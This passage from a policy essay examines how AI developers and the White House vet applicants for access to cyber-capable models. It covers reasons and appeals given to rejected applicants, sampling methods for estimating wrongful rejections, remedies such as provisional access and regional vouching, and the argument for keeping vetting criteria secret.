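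The watchlist has a similar bias. People who don't know they are on it have no reason to challenge it. When someone who has filed a redress inquiry also sues, agencies get ten days to send any new information about them, and GAO notes that the government may remove the person as a result. Someone who can afford a lawyer may therefore get a new review that others do not. Just Security adds that a removal may reflect new information as well as an original error, so the 88 removals are not a reliable count of mistakes.

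### What AI programmes offer

The table shows what a rejected applicant could expect in late 2026.

| Programme | Reasons | Second attempt or appeal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak, for individuals | Given for a lapsed plan or a missing security key, but not for a failed verification | Another attempt if the page offers one, but support staff cannot override the result |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | A list of general factors, and sometimes a request for more information | A new application after seven days, with no separate appeal described |
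| White House trusted partners | No public criteria | No public procedure |

A user who had failed verification wrote in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that only the lack of access kept them from buying a higher OpenAI plan. The rejection may therefore have cost OpenAI a sale.

OpenAI now tells members who lose access over their plan or security settings which requirement they no longer meet, so they can fix the problem and reapply. Someone who fails the eligibility check gets no such explanation, even if they had lost access through OpenAI's own error, as in the Daybreak Blue case. Organisations are better placed because they can ask their OpenAI account team about eligibility, but OpenAI does not promise them an appeal either.

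Applicants to Anthropic can follow their case online and download a copy of their application, but they cannot edit or cancel it. Someone who enters the wrong registration number may therefore have to wait for a rejection and then another seven days before reapplying. Reapplying works well for a mistake like this or a missing certificate, but it does little for an organisation that Anthropic turned down because of its country or customers, since those will be the same a week later. Anthropic does not say whether people or software do most of the reviewing at its lower tiers.

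A company left off the White House list may have no decision to challenge. American agencies must generally explain briefly why they denied a written application, but that duty may not apply if the arrangement is voluntary and the company never formally applied. In August it was unclear whether any foreign governments were on the list (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked who had access to the framework, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

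### Reviewing a random sample of rejections

A developer can look for wrongful rejections by fully reviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. An experienced reviewer might hold a video call with each applicant, speak to an employer or client and check the applicant's past work. The developer then admits only those who pass, which is much safer than admitting a random sample of rejected applicants to see what they do.

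Suppose 5,000 people from one region apply and the developer rejects 2,000 of them. Reviewers examine 100 of the 2,000 and find that 60 are legitimate. If the sample is typical, about 60% of the rejected, or 1,200 people, were legitimate. If the 3,000 people admitted are legitimate too:

false rejection rate = 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 3,000) = 29%

With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points either way, so the number of wrongful rejections is probably between 1,000 and 1,400, and the false rejection rate between about 25% and 32%. At $500 each, the 100 reviews would cost $50,000, and halving the margin of error would take four times as many.

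The developer could then compare regions. Suppose another region also has 5,000 applicants but only 500 rejections, and reviewers examine 100 of those rejections and find that 80 were of legitimate applicants. That implies 400 wrongful rejections and a false rejection rate of 8% (400 ÷ 4,900). A larger share of this region's rejections are mistaken (80% compared with 60%), but its legitimate applicants are far less likely to be rejected. If the developer published only the share of rejections that were mistaken, this region would wrongly appear to treat legitimate applicants worse.

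The assumption about the admitted group has little effect on the false rejection rate, which would still round to 29% if 30 of the 3,000 admitted were malicious. Missing replies matter more. If 30 of the 100 people in the sample never answer and reviewers clear 42 of the other 70, the legitimate share could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and the false rejection rate from 22% to 32%, before allowing for sampling error. The sample also excludes people who gave up before a decision or who live where the programme is unavailable.

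The most important assumption is that the reviewers are right. Let *a* be the share of legitimate people whom they clear and *b* the share of malign people whom they clear by mistake. Then:

true legitimate share = (share cleared − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose reviewers distrust unfamiliar documents and clear only 70% of legitimate people, along with 5% of malign ones. If they clear 60 of the 100, about 85 were legitimate, and the false rejection rate is 36%. Suppose instead that they clear 95% of legitimate people but are also persuaded by good stories to clear 40% of malign ones. Then only about 36 of the 100 were legitimate, and the rate is 20%. The gap between these two rates is wider than the full range of the margin of error, and more reviews by the same people would not narrow it.

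The lower figure is hard to believe because it requires about 1,270 of the 5,000 applicants to be malign. If only 1 in 500 were malign, as in the earlier examples, there would be 10 malign applicants, so at least 1,990 of the 2,000 rejections would be wrongful and the false rejection rate would be about 40%. Where malign applicants are rare, a review is therefore more likely to overlook wrongful rejections than to classify correct ones as wrongful.

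For this reason reviewers should separate people they have evidence against from people they cannot decide on. If they clear 60, find evidence of bad intent against three and cannot decide on 37, the false rejection rate is between 29% and 39%, again before allowing for chance. Reporting all 40 as correctly rejected would treat a lack of records as evidence of bad intent.

A developer can also test its reviewers by placing test files among real applications, without telling the reviewers which files are tests or what the original decision was. The test files could include those of members who have behaved well for a year and fake applications written by the developer's own security team. This test is limited because long-standing members probably have better records than the people the programme rejects, and the security team can only imitate the tricks it has thought of.

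### Remedies and their risks

Developers could publish refusals by country and type of institution at little extra cost, because they already collect applicants' names and addresses. The figures should also cover applications that were abandoned, are still pending, or ended with a lower tier than the applicant wanted. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2025) recommended similar annual public reports for the watchlist, including its redress process. An attacker might use the figures to decide where to set up a front company, but regional totals published a year late would be of little help. Figures for very small countries could identify individuals, as with Britain's checks on foreign researchers, so developers would have to combine them with neighbouring countries' figures or show them only to an outside auditor.

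Accepting other kinds of evidence would probably do the most good for thin-file applicants. Anthropic already lets a small testing firm submit a redacted report or client reference in place of a recognised accreditation, and a programme could do the same for individuals. But attackers may choose whichever proof is easiest to fake, and AI can write a convincing redacted report in minutes. Evidence that a third party can confirm is much safer. If a researcher in Nairobi says they reported a flaw to a software company, the reviewer can ask the company. This check costs $100 to $500 in staff time, far less than the $10,000 that access was worth in the earlier examples.

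A correction also needs to last. Travellers cleared by the redress programme may get a number to enter when they book flights, and the TSA keeps a list of people it has wrongly matched to the watchlist. A developer could likewise add a note to the account of someone who has passed a full review, so that a later automated check can't revoke their access without a person looking at the case. Someone could steal or sell a cleared account, but OpenAI's physical security keys already make this harder.

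Anthropic gives applicants for its higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest. A developer could extend this to applicants it can't yet clear for any tier by giving them provisional access, with a cap on use and no exploit writing. Suppose this access is worth $4,000 to a legitimate user and a malicious one could do $500,000 of harm with it. The decision rule then allows admission if the chance of misuse is below about 0.8%, which a group with one malicious member in 500 would meet. However, Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, which some organisations with confidential clients cannot accept. Monitoring also works poorly against someone who needs only one session to do the damage, so limits on what the model will do matter more than monitoring.

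Regional bodies could vouch for people whom a developer in San Francisco cannot assess. Many countries have a national team that responds to computer attacks, and its staff often know the local researchers. However, some of these teams belong to governments that spy on their own citizens, and a small body might sell its endorsement. A developer could limit the number of people each body puts forward and fully review a random sample of them. It would also have to pay the bodies for their work. A body that gets no benefit and loses its standing after one bad case will probably vouch only for the people who least need it, as American laboratories tended to do. Bodies would be less cautious about vouching if they were penalised for skipping checks rather than for every bad outcome.

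A rejected organisation can sometimes get an admitted one to do the work. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude on a customer's systems. The customer receives finished work that the firm has reviewed, and never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. Anthropic must approve each service separately, and aims to do so in about a week. Like the security products that run a model in the background, this suits a clinic better than an independent researcher. A managed service could also help an attacker who hires the firm to examine someone else's network, because the firm's report would show how to break in, so the firm must check that the customer owns the systems.

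Deadlines help only if something happens when the screener misses them. Some American export applications wait well past the 90-day legal limit, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews have overrun their target. Automatic approval at the deadline would be dangerous, because an attacker could flood the queue with applications and wait. Automatic refusal would give screeners a reason to delay. A safer rule would send late cases to a named senior reviewer and give applicants provisional access in the meantime. The UN's 60-day rule can favour the applicant by default because an independent person has already studied the case. PCLOB asked for reasonable timelines in No Fly cases, where most of the nine requests GAO counted were still open.

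### The argument for secrecy

Disclosing criteria can help the people a screener is trying to stop. The US government generally refuses to confirm whether someone is on the watchlist because, as GAO explains, confirmation could reveal how investigators identified them and let them change their behaviour or destroy evidence. Similarly, if an AI developer tells an applicant that their payment card matches one from a banned account, the applicant will use a different card next time.

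This is a good reason to hide signals that are easy to change, but many criteria are hard to change. The law on select agents lists every ground for barring someone, and a person with a conviction can't use the list to erase it. Anthropic publishes a fairly detailed list of the evidence it wants from testing firms. A malicious firm could use that list to prepare, but it would still have to stay in business for a year and employ two certified testers, which takes time and leaves records.

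Keeping the vetting rules secret can also hurt honest applicants more than attackers. An attacker with ten false identities can submit ten slightly different applications and work out the rules from the results, while a hospital has only one identity and usually one chance to get its application right.

A developer could give rejected applicants a basic reason without disclosing its whole file, such as that it couldn't read their document, couldn't confirm their employer or doesn't offer the programme in their country. If it gave a vague answer only when it suspected misuse, the vague answer would reveal the suspicion. It could avoid this by also giving vague answers to some applicants it doesn't suspect, but they would then need an easy way to reach a human reviewer.

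For the remaining cases, someone independent could see the evidence on the applicant's behalf. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked the government to study whether lawyers with security clearance could represent people in watchlist cases, and the UN's Ombudsperson already has a similar role in sanctions cases. AI developers could jointly pay for a reviewer with the power to order a new decision by different staff. The reviewer would not have the power to admit applicants, because developers may reasonably object to an outsider admitting someone they consider dangerous. The cost would be modest if the reviewer took only cases left unresolved by a second human check.

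The White House has a plausible reason to keep its tests of dangerous capabilities secret, but its reason for hiding the rules for becoming a trusted partner is much less clear. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when they previewed the framework, so some companies already know more than others. Officials could publish the partner criteria and a way to apply while keeping the capability tests classified.
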